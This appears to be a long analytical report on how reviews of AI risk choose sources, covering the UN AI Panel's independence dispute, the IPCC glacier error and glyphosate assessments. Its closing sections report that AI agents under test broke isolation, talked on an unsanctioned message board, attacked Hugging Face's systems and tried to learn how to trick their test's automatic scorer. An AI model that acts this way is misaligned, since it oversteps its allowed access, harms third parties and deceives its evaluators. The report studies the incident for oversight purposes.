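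The UN Panel's members do not seem to have worked from one well-kept register. Their reference list has 386 entries, and at least seven works appear twice. Four papers on AI companions recur in the same order about ten entries later, as if someone had joined two people's lists. Two entries on language technology for African healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them contains an error. These errors may not affect any finding, but a sentence that cited both copies of a paper would appear to be supported by two studies instead of one.

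Keeping a register would not have taken long. At ten minutes an entry, 386 entries would take about 64 hours, or a little over an hour and a half for each of the 40 members. Recording rejected sources, which readers cannot identify from the published report, would take more time.

A comment log lists each comment on a draft, the passage it concerns, the writers' answer and any change they made. It protects critics from being quietly ignored and lets readers see whether a company or government repeatedly got its way. But some people comment less frankly when they know the public will read their comments. Publishing the log without names would reassure them, though it would hide which company or government had asked for a change.

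An archive keeps each source as the writers saw it, even if a web page later changes or an author revises a preprint. After a correction like the one METR made in March 2026, an archived copy shows which values a review used. For unpublished items, the archive may hold the only copy a reviewer can check.

A declaration of interest lists the jobs, payments, shares, grants and close relationships that could affect a person's judgement. It is most useful when someone compares it with the register before screening starts. If a member has shares in a company whose model was tested in a preprint, another member can then screen it.

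### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

On 8 July 2026, the day after the Geneva Dialogue ended, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Their main criticism was that the Panel's report names its donors but does not give amounts or conditions, separate money from help in kind, or itemise the members' interests. They also criticised the Panel's use of developers' evidence and its treatment of disagreement. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

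In the report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, and says the Panel could not have done its work without its supporters. Because the Panel depends on them so heavily, the size of each contribution matters. The Panel could probably survive losing one of four equal donors, but not one that provided nine tenths of its funding. Conditions matter too, because money for a meeting room gives a donor less influence than money for a brief on a chosen subject. Spain may have contributed by hosting the members' April retreat in Madrid, but the report does not say.

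Tucker and colleagues wrote that none of this is evidence of capture, meaning control of the Panel by the interests it assesses. But they went too far in claiming that neither the report nor the documents that set up the Panel address independence from industry or from states. The report has a section on the members' independence, and the resolution requires members to disclose their interests. The stronger part of the objection is that the public cannot check these disclosures. The UN presumably holds the declarations and could publish them with little work.

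Other international bodies handle this in different ways. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, authors disclose in confidence to a standing committee. Confidentiality may encourage fuller answers, especially about family or money, but outsiders must trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues prefer publication and a committee that can require members to stand aside from a decision. That combination suits the UN Panel better than confidentiality alone, because so much AI research depends on industry money.

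They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no country's money is tied to a particular output, and they want the secretariat clearly separated from the scientific work. At present, the same secretariat raises funds, supports the drafting and handles communications. Bengio ended his June briefing by asking the governments present for contributions towards more in-person meetings. A co-chair who has to ask for money has a reason to avoid offending potential donors, even if this never affects the text.

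Employment raises a similar problem. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the General Assembly settled the Panel's design, would have kept all four off the main committee. It recommended excluding anyone currently employed or substantially paid by industry or government, but not former employees. Companies would have advised through a separate council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The Panel would have kept access to much of the companies' knowledge, but their employees would have had no role in approving the annual report. The committee would also have lost some of the people who best understand how developers build frontier models, and former employees, who would have remained eligible,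 may still hold shares.

The dispute sharpened on 25 September, four days after the Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", which could mean conflicts that members had declared, as expert bodies routinely handle, or a concealed conflict or one that altered the text, either of which would be far more serious.

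At least one financial connection is on record elsewhere. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, quotes a disclosure in The Guardian that the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares. The disclosure did not give the size of the holding, and the fund that supports the Panel may be a separate legal entity from the one that bought the shares. On this evidence, organisations under the Omidyar name have backed both the Panel and a company whose models it assesses. It is an inference that the money influenced a finding, and proving it would take evidence such as a donor's comment on a draft or a record of a source that members dropped under pressure.

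The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and as the founder of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. These roles are useful to know because Tucker and colleagues suspect that the report's emphasis on frontier and catastrophic risk follows the research interests of its best-known members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. But a short biography like this reveals little, because it lists posts and leaves out who funds the work, which a declaration would cover.

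The Panel has formal safeguards against outside influence. Members serve in a personal capacity and, according to the report, had full discretion over its content. They are also UN "experts on mission", a status with its own regulations on conduct and accountability. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the General Assembly in June that a group of 40 experts is still subject to the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field. "We felt it," she said, adding that the Panel had resisted it.

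These safeguards deal mainly with instructions, but most of the dispute is about interests. Suppose the preprint had tested Anthropic's models. A member who screened it could work for a competitor, or have a research grant from an Anthropic investor, and still keep the promise because nobody had told them what to conclude. To prevent this, the Panel would need a rule that such a member hands the preprint to someone else, and a register that shows readers who took it over.

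## Writing the rule on which sources count

An admission rule sets out which sources the writers of a review may use as evidence. Without one, each writer applies a private standard, and two chapters of the same report can treat the same kind of document differently. With a written rule, anyone who objects to the preprint on week-long programming projects also has to show that it fails a test everybody knew in advance, not just that they dislike its result.

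### Six tests and what they let through

Peer review is the most familiar test. Independent referees have approved the source before publication, so the report's writers don't have to do all the checking themselves. But referees usually judge a paper as written and don't repeat the experiment, so a wrong result with a plausible method can pass. The test also excludes most of what AI developers and testing institutes publish about new models, because they rarely send it to a journal. Peer review also delays publication. If a journal takes nine months to publish a study of a capability that doubles every four to seven months, the delay alone makes the figure too low by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8.

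A rule based on public availability admits any source readers can obtain, even a poor system card or blog post. It excludes confidential work regardless of quality, such as a test that a national institute ran for its own government. The World Health Organization's cancer agency applies a strict version that excludes unpublished studies. The rule also needs to define "available". The IPCC includes anything people can buy, so a paywalled journal paper qualifies.

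Writers can instead judge the method themselves. They might look at how many tasks the researchers used, how they chose them, and whether anyone else could repeat the work. Of the six tests, this one most directly addresses whether the result is likely to be right. Writers using it would admit a careful preprint and reject a peer-reviewed paper with a very poor sample. It is also the slowest test, and the outcome depends on who judges. If the rule leaves "quality" undefined, a participant who wants to keep out an unwelcome source can always call it low quality.

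A rule about who produced the source is much quicker to apply. A review could refuse everything from companies, or accept only documents from governments and international organisations. That would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but the producer's identity is weak evidence of accuracy, since a developer can report a failed safety test honestly and a ministry can publish a bad estimate. A milder rule would admit the source and label it with its producer.

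The cut-off date is also a test, and it can be hard to apply because a document can have several dates. Suppose a research institute posts a preprint in November and corrects its main result in January. If the review applies a December cut-off literally, it will include the uncorrected version and exclude the correction.

Language is the test that reviews are most likely to apply without writing it down, because writers cite what they can read. Chinese companies and institutes publish a good deal about their own models, some of it only in Chinese, and a team that works in English can miss it without deciding to exclude it. A written rule on language at least makes somebody responsible for translation.

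A review can apply any of these tests as a strict requirement or as a preference. Under a rule of "peer-reviewed sources first", it can still use a preprint if nothing better exists, which "peer-reviewed sources only" would forbid.

### The Safety Report's one sentence on quality

The rule on sources for the *International AI Safety Report* is a few lines in the principles that the UK government published in February 2024. The principles allow for some sources without peer review because the field is moving fast. Reports should still be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources", but the principles do not define "high-quality". Other paragraphs require reports to be transparent about their sources and their contributors' interests, and to acknowledge the limitations of the evidence where relevant.

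The first report partly filled that gap. Its introduction listed indicators of a good source: it makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods, admits its limitations and has influenced other scientists. A source could lack some of these and still qualify. Most of them are sensible, but influence is an odd choice because a month-old preprint from an unknown group has had no time to influence anybody, while a flawed paper from a famous laboratory may have influenced hundreds of people.

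The 2026 edition doesn't repeat this list in its introduction or in its account of how the team worked. Bengio and colleagues describe their material there only as a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence. The government had meant to review the principles before any later report, so the writers may have worked from a newer text. But the 2026 edition gives readers less help than the first report did in understanding why one company web page was included and another wasn't.

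The 2026 edition's reference list uses an asterisk to mark "industry-affiliated" sources, which are those published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half of their authors working for one. This warning is useful, but it doesn't cover all industry involvement. A paper by three academics and three company employees gets no asterisk unless a company published it. Academic work that a company paid for doesn't get one either.

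The writers also don't seem to have applied the label consistently. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions and the AlphaFold 3 paper by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have none either. All three appeared in a journal or at a peer-reviewed conference, while preprints by company researchers nearby in the list do have asterisks. Perhaps whoever added the asterisks thought peer-reviewed papers didn't need them, even when the authors worked for a company. If so, the label combines affiliation with peer review, which readers would want to keep separate because peer review doesn't remove an author's financial interest in the result.

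### The UN Panel's missing rule

The UN Panel does not appear to have published any rule on sources. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research". It also named guiding principles such as scientific credibility and rigour, but these can't determine whether a particular document should be admitted.

The resolution left the details to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres told the members at their first meeting in March 2026 that they would establish their working methods within a few months (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Panel's *FAQ* covers the disclosure of interests and explains that the UN does not review or approve the findings, but it does not cover how members choose or reject a source. The Panel's preliminary report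 describes its material only as the best available evidence.

The members may have agreed on a rule among themselves, but outsiders can't hold them to an unpublished rule or tell whether all seven working groups followed it. In their criticism of the Panel in Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues make a published method their first recommendation, including how members assess evidence and decide when they disagree. This would take the Panel very little work, and even one page would let readers distinguish a source that the members rejected from one they never considered.

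The words "existing research" are the closest the Panel's mandate comes to limiting its sources. They suggest that the Panel should not run its own experiments, but it is less clear whether they exclude any existing material. A record of a break-in isn't research in the ordinary sense, yet the Panel's first thematic brief used the Hugging Face breach as its central evidence and considered it alongside wider research on AI agents, as the United Nations release explains. That was a reasonable reading of the mandate, since a review of AI risks would be much less useful if it had to wait for academics to write up each incident. But the members made that choice without a public rule, and they could make the opposite choice next time.

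### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC has a far more detailed rule, and much of its present wording dates from the aftermath of a mistake about glaciers.

In 2007 the IPCC's Working Group II published its part of the fourth climate assessment. The chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by projecting that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Both figures were also impossible, because the region's glaciers cover only some tens of thousands of square kilometres.

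The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF, which relied on a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. That article was based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. According to the article, he was talking about the central and eastern Himalayas, and the written report of the working group he led gave no such date. By the time his remark to a journalist became an IPCC finding, it covered the whole mountain range.

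The areas seem to have come from a different source, a 1996 report for UNESCO in which the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov estimated that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Somebody apparently changed 2350 to 2035 and applied the worldwide figures to the Himalayas. The glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues traced these origins in a letter to *Science* in January 2010.

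A table in the same chapter contained another error that anyone with a calculator could have found. It listed the Pindari glacier's retreat between 1845 and 1966 as 2,840 metres, or 135.2 metres a year. That rate comes from dividing by 21, but the period is 121 years, so the correct rate is about 23.5 metres a year.

The draft had gone through expert and government review. One expert pointed out the contradiction between disappearing and shrinking, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but the authors kept it. Governments approve only the summary for policymakers line by line, and they "accept" the chapters without discussing the text in detail. The 2035 date wasn't in the summary, so the later vote by governments offered little protection.

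The IPCC already had a rule for such sources. The procedures it adopted four years before the report came out (IPCC, 2003) included an annex on unpublished or non-peer-reviewed sources, and chapter teams were supposed to check the quality and validity of each one. On 20 January 2010, the IPCC expressed regret for the paragraph and conceded that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

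In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro reported that August and did not recommend restricting the IPCC to peer-reviewed work. According to a count the committee cited, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science volume of the IPCC's third assessment, from 2001, 59% in the volume on impacts and only 36% in the volume on mitigation. A rule admitting only such articles would have removed almost two thirds of the mitigation volume's references.

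The committee asked instead for clearer guidance on how to judge such sources, a list of unacceptable types, and a label in the report on every source that had not been peer reviewed. It also wanted review editors to ensure that authors properly addressed reviewers' comments. It found that the IPCC had been slow to respond after critics pointed out the error.

An IPCC task group also argued that briefings at authors' meetings and short guidance notes would be the most effective way to improve practice. This fits the glacier case well, because the authors had needed a habit of reading the documents their sources relied on, more than they had needed a new prohibition.

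### What the IPCC now admits and refuses

The governments amended the IPCC's procedures in 2011, and the latest revision (IPCC, 2013) includes the changes. Under these rules, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature when available. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations, but they then have extra responsibility for the quality of these sources. Each chapter team must check every source before using it, including peer-reviewed ones.

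Newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources of scientific information, which leaves a little room for exceptions. Blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media and personal communications of scientific results are never acceptable, so an author can't cite results emailed by a colleague, however eminent.

Under the IPCC's procedures, an author who wants to use a source that is neither publicly available nor for sale must send a full copy to the technical support unit. The IPCC's secretariat stores the copy after publication in case somebody later alleges an error. The same applies to journal papers still awaiting publication when the draft is out for review. A source that is not in English needs an abstract or executive summary in English.

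The IPCC followed the InterAcademy Council in listing unacceptable types of sources, but its annex doesn't require authors to mark sources that weren't peer reviewed. Authors put all their sources in one reference list, so a reader of an IPCC chapter has to look up a reference to find out whether it was peer reviewed. The Safety Report's use of an asterisk shows that marking sources is practical, though its writers use it to mark affiliation rather than peer review.

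The governments also adopted a protocol for correcting errors. It covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote the report, such as misreading a source. Nobody can use it to bring in research from after the cut-off date, even if that research proves the report wrong.

The new list alone would probably not have stopped the glacier error. The chapter cited a WWF report, and authors may still use reports from international organisations. The IPCC now refuses magazine articles like the one behind the WWF report, but the chapter didn't cite that article. Checking every source, which the rules already required in 2003, could have caught the mistake.

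In 2012, *New Scientist* criticised the IPCC's decisions on literature that had not been peer-reviewed, and the IPCC's secretariat issued a statement to clarify them, according to IISD (2012).

An AI review could copy most of the IPCC's text, but the ban on blogs would exclude serious work that researchers in this field publish on their own websites. METR, for example, published its *Time Horizon 1.1* measurements as a post on its site. Read literally, the IPCC's rule would exclude that post, although the same text in a PDF with a cover page could be admitted as a report from a research institution. The ban makes sense for a field where scientists publish important results in journals and use blogs for comment. An AI review would do better to drop the ban and keep the duty to check sources.

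The IPCC's rule for its short Technical Papers would cause even more trouble. These papers may draw only on the text of existing IPCC reports and on the studies, models and scenarios those reports used. If the UN Panel had such a rule for its thematic briefs, it could not have written the one on the Hugging Face breach, because the preliminary report came out before the breach.

### Rules without a quality test

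Some reviews do without a quality test. The global stocktake under the Paris Agreement relies on a list of permitted inputs, which governments negotiated and adopted in 2018 as part of decision 19/CMA.1. Paragraph 36 lists the subjects on which the stocktake should gather information, such as emissions, adaptation and finance. Paragraph 37 lists the kinds of document:

- reports, communications and voluntary submissions from governments
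- the latest IPCC reports
- reports from the various bodies that serve the climate treaties, and syntheses by the treaty secretariat
- relevant reports from UN agencies, other international organisations and regional groups
- submissions from observer organisations and other stakeholders that are not parties to the agreement

A government report is admitted because a government wrote it, and nobody has to judge its method first. The decision adds one odd condition, that reports from UN agencies and other international organisations should be "supportive of the UNFCCC process", meaning the process under the UN climate convention. An accurate report could fail this condition because it tests the report's attitude to the process.

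The list is open-ended, and governments discussed it again before the first stocktake. According to draft wording in UNFCCC's *Sources of input for the Global Stocktake* (2021), the list was comprehensive enough and needed no additions. UNFCCC's *Sources of input for the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement* (2021), an informal note from two days later, recorded a range of views. Governments were also discussing how to handle a potentially large number of submissions from non-government groups. This difficulty arises because anybody may submit. The list therefore excludes almost nothing, and the people who read and summarise the submissions make the real selection.

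Governments can also disagree over the balance between the entries. An undated UNFCCC negotiating text contains a paragraph on ensuring a "balance between IPCC and non-IPCC inputs". The paragraph is in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed on. Such a balance would mean weighing documents by origin, whatever their quality. A single submission from a government would be weighed against an IPCC report that hundreds of scientists wrote over several years. Balance can be defended, though, because the IPCC's reports reflect which countries have well-funded climate research, and other documents may be the only record of what a poor country has experienced.

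The Universal Periodic Review of the UN Human Rights Council is simpler still. Every few years, governments examine the human rights record of each UN member state. Under the Council's resolution 5/1 of 2007, they work from three documents. The state under review writes a national report of at most 20 pages. The UN human rights office compiles up to ten pages from the reports of UN treaty bodies, independent UN experts and other official UN documents. It also summarises information from other stakeholders, mainly non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions, in up to ten more pages.

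Only the stakeholders' information has to be "credible and reliable". The state's own report doesn't, although the state has the most obvious reason to slant its account. This seems backwards as a quality test, but using three documents keeps the state from blocking criticism, which a quality test can't do. A government that dislikes what a human rights group has written about its prisons can dispute it in the meeting, but it has no veto over the stakeholder summary. If sources had to be admitted by consensus, the same government might have kept the material out altogether.

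The drawback is that nobody has to reconcile the documents. If the national report and the stakeholder summary give different numbers of deaths in custody, both numbers stand. This suits a procedure in which governments question one another and make recommendations, but it would suit a scientific review less well, because its readers want to know which number to believe. The human rights office also has considerable quiet influence, because it decides what goes into the ten pages.

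| Review | Kind of rule | Who settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Quality test, with "high-quality" undefined in the principles | The writers, and finally the Chair |
| UN Panel | None published | The members |
| IPCC | Quality test, plus a list of refused types | The chapter's authors, with guidance from review editors |
| Climate stocktake | Open list of permitted sources | Governments, by negotiation |
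| Universal Periodic Review | Fixed channels by origin | The UN human rights office, when it compiles and summarises |

A quality test gives power to whoever judges quality, which works well if the judges are competent and have to explain their decisions. Lists and channels need much less judgement and are harder to manipulate case by case, but they let in bad documents of an accepted kind and require a sponsor for good documents of any other kind. An AI review could combine these approaches by guaranteeing developers, national institutes and independent researchers a channel each for submitting evidence, then having its writers test the quality of everything submitted.

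### Five sources under six rules

Suppose five documents are candidates for citation in an AI review, all public, in English and from before the cut-off date. The first is our preprint on week-long programming projects. The second is a system card in which a company reports how much its new model helped novices with laboratory work. The third is a national AI institute's published evaluation of the same model. The fourth is a newspaper report that an AI agent deleted a hospital's appointment records, and the fifth is a research organisation's survey of expert forecasts about AI agents in 2030.

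The table applies the five arrangements above to them and, for comparison, a rule that admits only peer-reviewed work. The entries for the stocktake and the Universal Periodic Review assume that an AI review has copied the rule unchanged. The entries for the UN Panel can only be guesses based on the words "existing research".

| Source | Peer-reviewed only | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC | Stocktake list | Three human rights documents |
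|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | No | Yes, if the writers rate it highly | Probably | Yes, after a check | Only if someone submits or reports it | Only through a stakeholder or the state |
| System card | No | Yes, if rated highly; marked with an asterisk | Probably | Yes, as an industry report, after a check | If the company submits it | Through the state's report, or perhaps a stakeholder |
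| National institute's evaluation | No | Yes, if rated highly | Probably | Yes, as a government report, after a check | Yes, from the government | Yes, in the state's report |
| News report of the incident | No | Doubtful | Unclear | Generally no | Only inside a submission | Only inside a submission or report |
| Forecast | No | Yes, if rated highly | Probably | Yes, as an institute's report, after a check | If submitted, or if a listed body publishes it | Only inside a submission or report |

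A review of frontier AI that admitted only peer-reviewed sources would have little or nothing to cite on current systems, and would have to describe ones that companies had already replaced.

The entries for the Safety Report depend almost entirely on how a writer interprets "high-quality", so two conscientious writers could fill in that column differently. One might admit the system card because it describes the laboratory test in detail, while another might reject it because the company doesn't discuss objections or let anyone repeat the work. The first report's indicators give some support to both decisions.

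The news report is the hardest case. The IPCC is right to be wary of news reports for a claim like the one about glaciers, where a magazine was repeating a scientist's prediction and better sources should have existed. But after an incident, a journalist who interviewed the hospital's engineers may have produced the only public record. The IPCC's text concerns newspapers as sources of *scientific* information, and an AI review could build on that wording. It could cite the newspaper for the fact that the records disappeared, but require a technical investigation before stating why the agent deleted them. If no investigation appears, the review should report the event and leave the cause open.

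Forecasts raise a different difficulty because nobody can check the result when they are admitted. The writers can only check how the organisation chose its experts, what it asked them, and how its earlier forecasts turned out. For the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues developed capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios for 2030 with the OECD, which also has a nominee on the advisory panel. This gave them forecasts on the questions they cared about, but it also meant they were judging sources they had helped to produce. A rule could allow this and still require someone else to screen the forecasts.

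The national institute's evaluation is the easiest to admit. Under the stocktake's list and in the human rights documents, it qualifies because a government backs it, even if the company gave the testers three days and a restricted version of the model.

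## Using evidence from developers and evidence that cannot be published

Developers know far more about their own frontier models than anyone else. They can run a model with its safeguards switched off, read the reasoning it writes out before answering, and search the data they trained it on. Most outsiders can only use the finished product. When a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, it usually chooses the tests, the conditions and which results to publish.

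The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its preliminary report that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods themselves. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set the level of risk at which they restrict a model, without outside verification.

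The Umeå researchers objected in Tech Policy Press that the Panel calls developers' self-assessment a weakness but relies heavily on it for its own claims about capabilities, citing benchmark scores and the doubling time for software tasks as examples. They argued that the Panel can't do both without stating how it corrects for the weakness.

Calling the doubling time "developer-adjacent" is only partly fair, because METR, which measured it, is a nonprofit that sets its own tasks. But METR accepts free use of companies' models and needs their cooperation, so the researchers had some reason to use the term.

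They could have made a stronger case from the Panel's box on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Panel writes there that a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from roughly 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The box's references include an Anthropic announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

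These claims depend on the companies to different degrees. OpenBSD is open-source software, so any expert can check that the flaw existed. Checking that the model found it without human help is much harder, because only the people who ran the model saw how much guidance it had. The Firefox figure comes from a user of the model, who has less reason than Anthropic to overstate its abilities, but the number of fixes also depends on how many engineers were looking for flaws that month. Labelling the whole box "developer evidence" would hide these differences.

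Developers don't always have the same reason to exaggerate. A company wants customers to believe that its model is capable and regulators to believe that it is safe. It may therefore present its test results in ways that make the model look good at programming but of little help with weapons. Reviewers can't correct for this by marking down every company figure by a fixed amount.

A company can also mislead readers by omitting results, even if everything it publishes is accurate. Suppose it tests a model under ten settings and the model shows a dangerous ability in two of them. A system card that described only the other eight would give the false impression that the tests found no dangerous ability.

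### Glyphosate

Chemical regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because manufacturers pay for many of the safety studies on their own products. The closest precedent is glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

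IARC and the European regulators had different rules on sources. IARC's experts use studies that journals have published or accepted, along with publicly available government documents. EU law requires companies seeking pesticide approval to submit safety studies and recent peer-reviewed literature. In 2015, European regulators could read the companies' unpublished studies in full, but most outside scientists could not.

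In 2019, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook published the best-known count of the evidence in the journal *Environmental Sciences Europe*. It compares IARC with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also used manufacturers' unpublished studies and disagreed with IARC. The count is therefore only indirect evidence about the European decision. Benbrook counted tests of genotoxicity (damage to genetic material), which is one way a chemical can cause cancer.

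| Tests of | Manufacturers' tests cited by the EPA | Of these, positive | Tests in the public literature | Of these, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate alone | 52 | 1 (2%) | 52 | 35 (67%) |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 43 | 0 | 65 | 49 (75%) |

Of the 118 genotoxicity tests in IARC's main tables, 83 (70%) were positive, compared with about 1% of the manufacturers' tests. Benbrook, who counted the tests, had served as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate, so he also had an interest in the question, but other researchers can repeat his count from the agencies' documents.

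Manufacturers may have avoided or hidden bad results, but the gap also has more innocent explanations. Manufacturers mostly ran the standard tests that regulators ask for, many of them on bacteria, while academics tried a wider range of methods. Academics also find it easier to publish positive results than negative ones. The two sets of studies may therefore have been biased in opposite directions, and excluding either set would have left the other's bias in place.

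The rule on sources explains only part of the disagreement between EFSA and IARC. EFSA assessed the active ingredient, while IARC gave weight to studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals too. IARC also considered the studies of farm workers slightly stronger evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a type of cancer, than EFSA did.

The animal studies show most clearly that IARC and European regulators did not disagree only because they admitted different evidence. IARC relied partly on two mouse studies commissioned by manufacturers, which it could admit because public documents described them in enough detail. European regulators had the same studies but concluded that glyphosate had not caused the tumours. IARC's experts gave weight to a trend in which tumours became more common as the dose rose. The European assessors relied more on comparing each dosed group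 with the undosed mice and on how often such tumours appear in untreated mice.

People often attribute the dispute to the difference between hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and risk, which also depends on how much of it people are exposed to. This explanation fits the EPA better than EFSA, because the EPA concentrated on ordinary dietary exposure, while EFSA's 2015 conclusion on cancer was also about hazard. Scientists involved in the European assessment wrote in *Archives of Toxicology* in 2017 that the different data could partly explain the disagreement, and that the two sides had also used different methods to evaluate the evidence.

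The EU later made much of the evidence public. In 2019 its General Court ruled against EFSA's refusal to release parts of the manufacturers' cancer studies. Under a law that has applied since March 2021, companies must notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission before the work starts, and EFSA publishes the studies they submit, apart from confidential parts. This makes it hard for a company to quietly drop a study whose result it dislikes. AI developers could similarly tell a national AI institute which safety tests they are about to run. A company that tested ten settings and got bad results in two would then have to explain why its system card described only eight.

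AI also has a counterpart to the difference between the active ingredient and the commercial product, because a developer can test a model alone or the whole product with its filters, tools and monitoring. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks evaluators should test the deployed system, including its users and environment. A company's test of the model and an outsider's test of the product may produce different results simply because they test different things.

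### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Three public accounts of the break-in come from people with direct access to records of it, and each account is based on different records.

Hugging Face published the first disclosure on 16 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. But it did not know which model had carried out the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The public learned which model it was only when OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

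The other two accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR and Redwood both host this joint report, so a review that cited each copy separately would count one investigation twice. A Fortune headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), might lead readers to expect separate reports from METR and Redwood.

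| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had access to | Its own systems and the agents' logs on a code sandbox | Its own staff, systems and models | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers |
| Could establish | What the agents did on its platform | Where the attack came from and what preceded it | How the agents cooperated and the reasons they gave |
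| Could not establish | Which model was responsible | An independent judgement of its own conduct | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |

Hugging Face had the only records of its own systems that didn't come from OpenAI. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post by skybrian, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes a narrower statement about what the attack exposed, which says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to the cybersecurity tests they were taking. Hugging Face also has a reputation to protect, and customers will want to believe that the damage was small.

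OpenAI could trace the events much further back. Its report describes agents leaving messages for one another as early as May, during training. It also gives more detail about the damage, including that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Some of what OpenAI disclosed is embarrassing. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a further compromise and an outage, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed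 warnings.

A company has little reason to invent failures like these, so a review can cite them with some confidence. Claims that favour the company need more care. For example, OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. That may well be true, but OpenAI benefits if people believe it. OpenAI hired or consulted outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate "key findings". Before giving weight to that validation, reviewers would want to know which findings CrowdStrike checked and what data it used.

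The METR and Redwood investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' scope also excluded judging the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how OpenAI had investigated it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims. OpenAI therefore remains the only detailed source on whether its staff should have acted sooner.

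### What the investigators could and could not check

Within that scope, the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

They also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, which fits the names of the five datasets. After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing the answers seemed to matter less to them. The dataset names alone could not have settled this. The motive matters for a review of AI risk because an agent that tries to deceive its examiner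 raises more doubt about test results in general than one that copies an answer.

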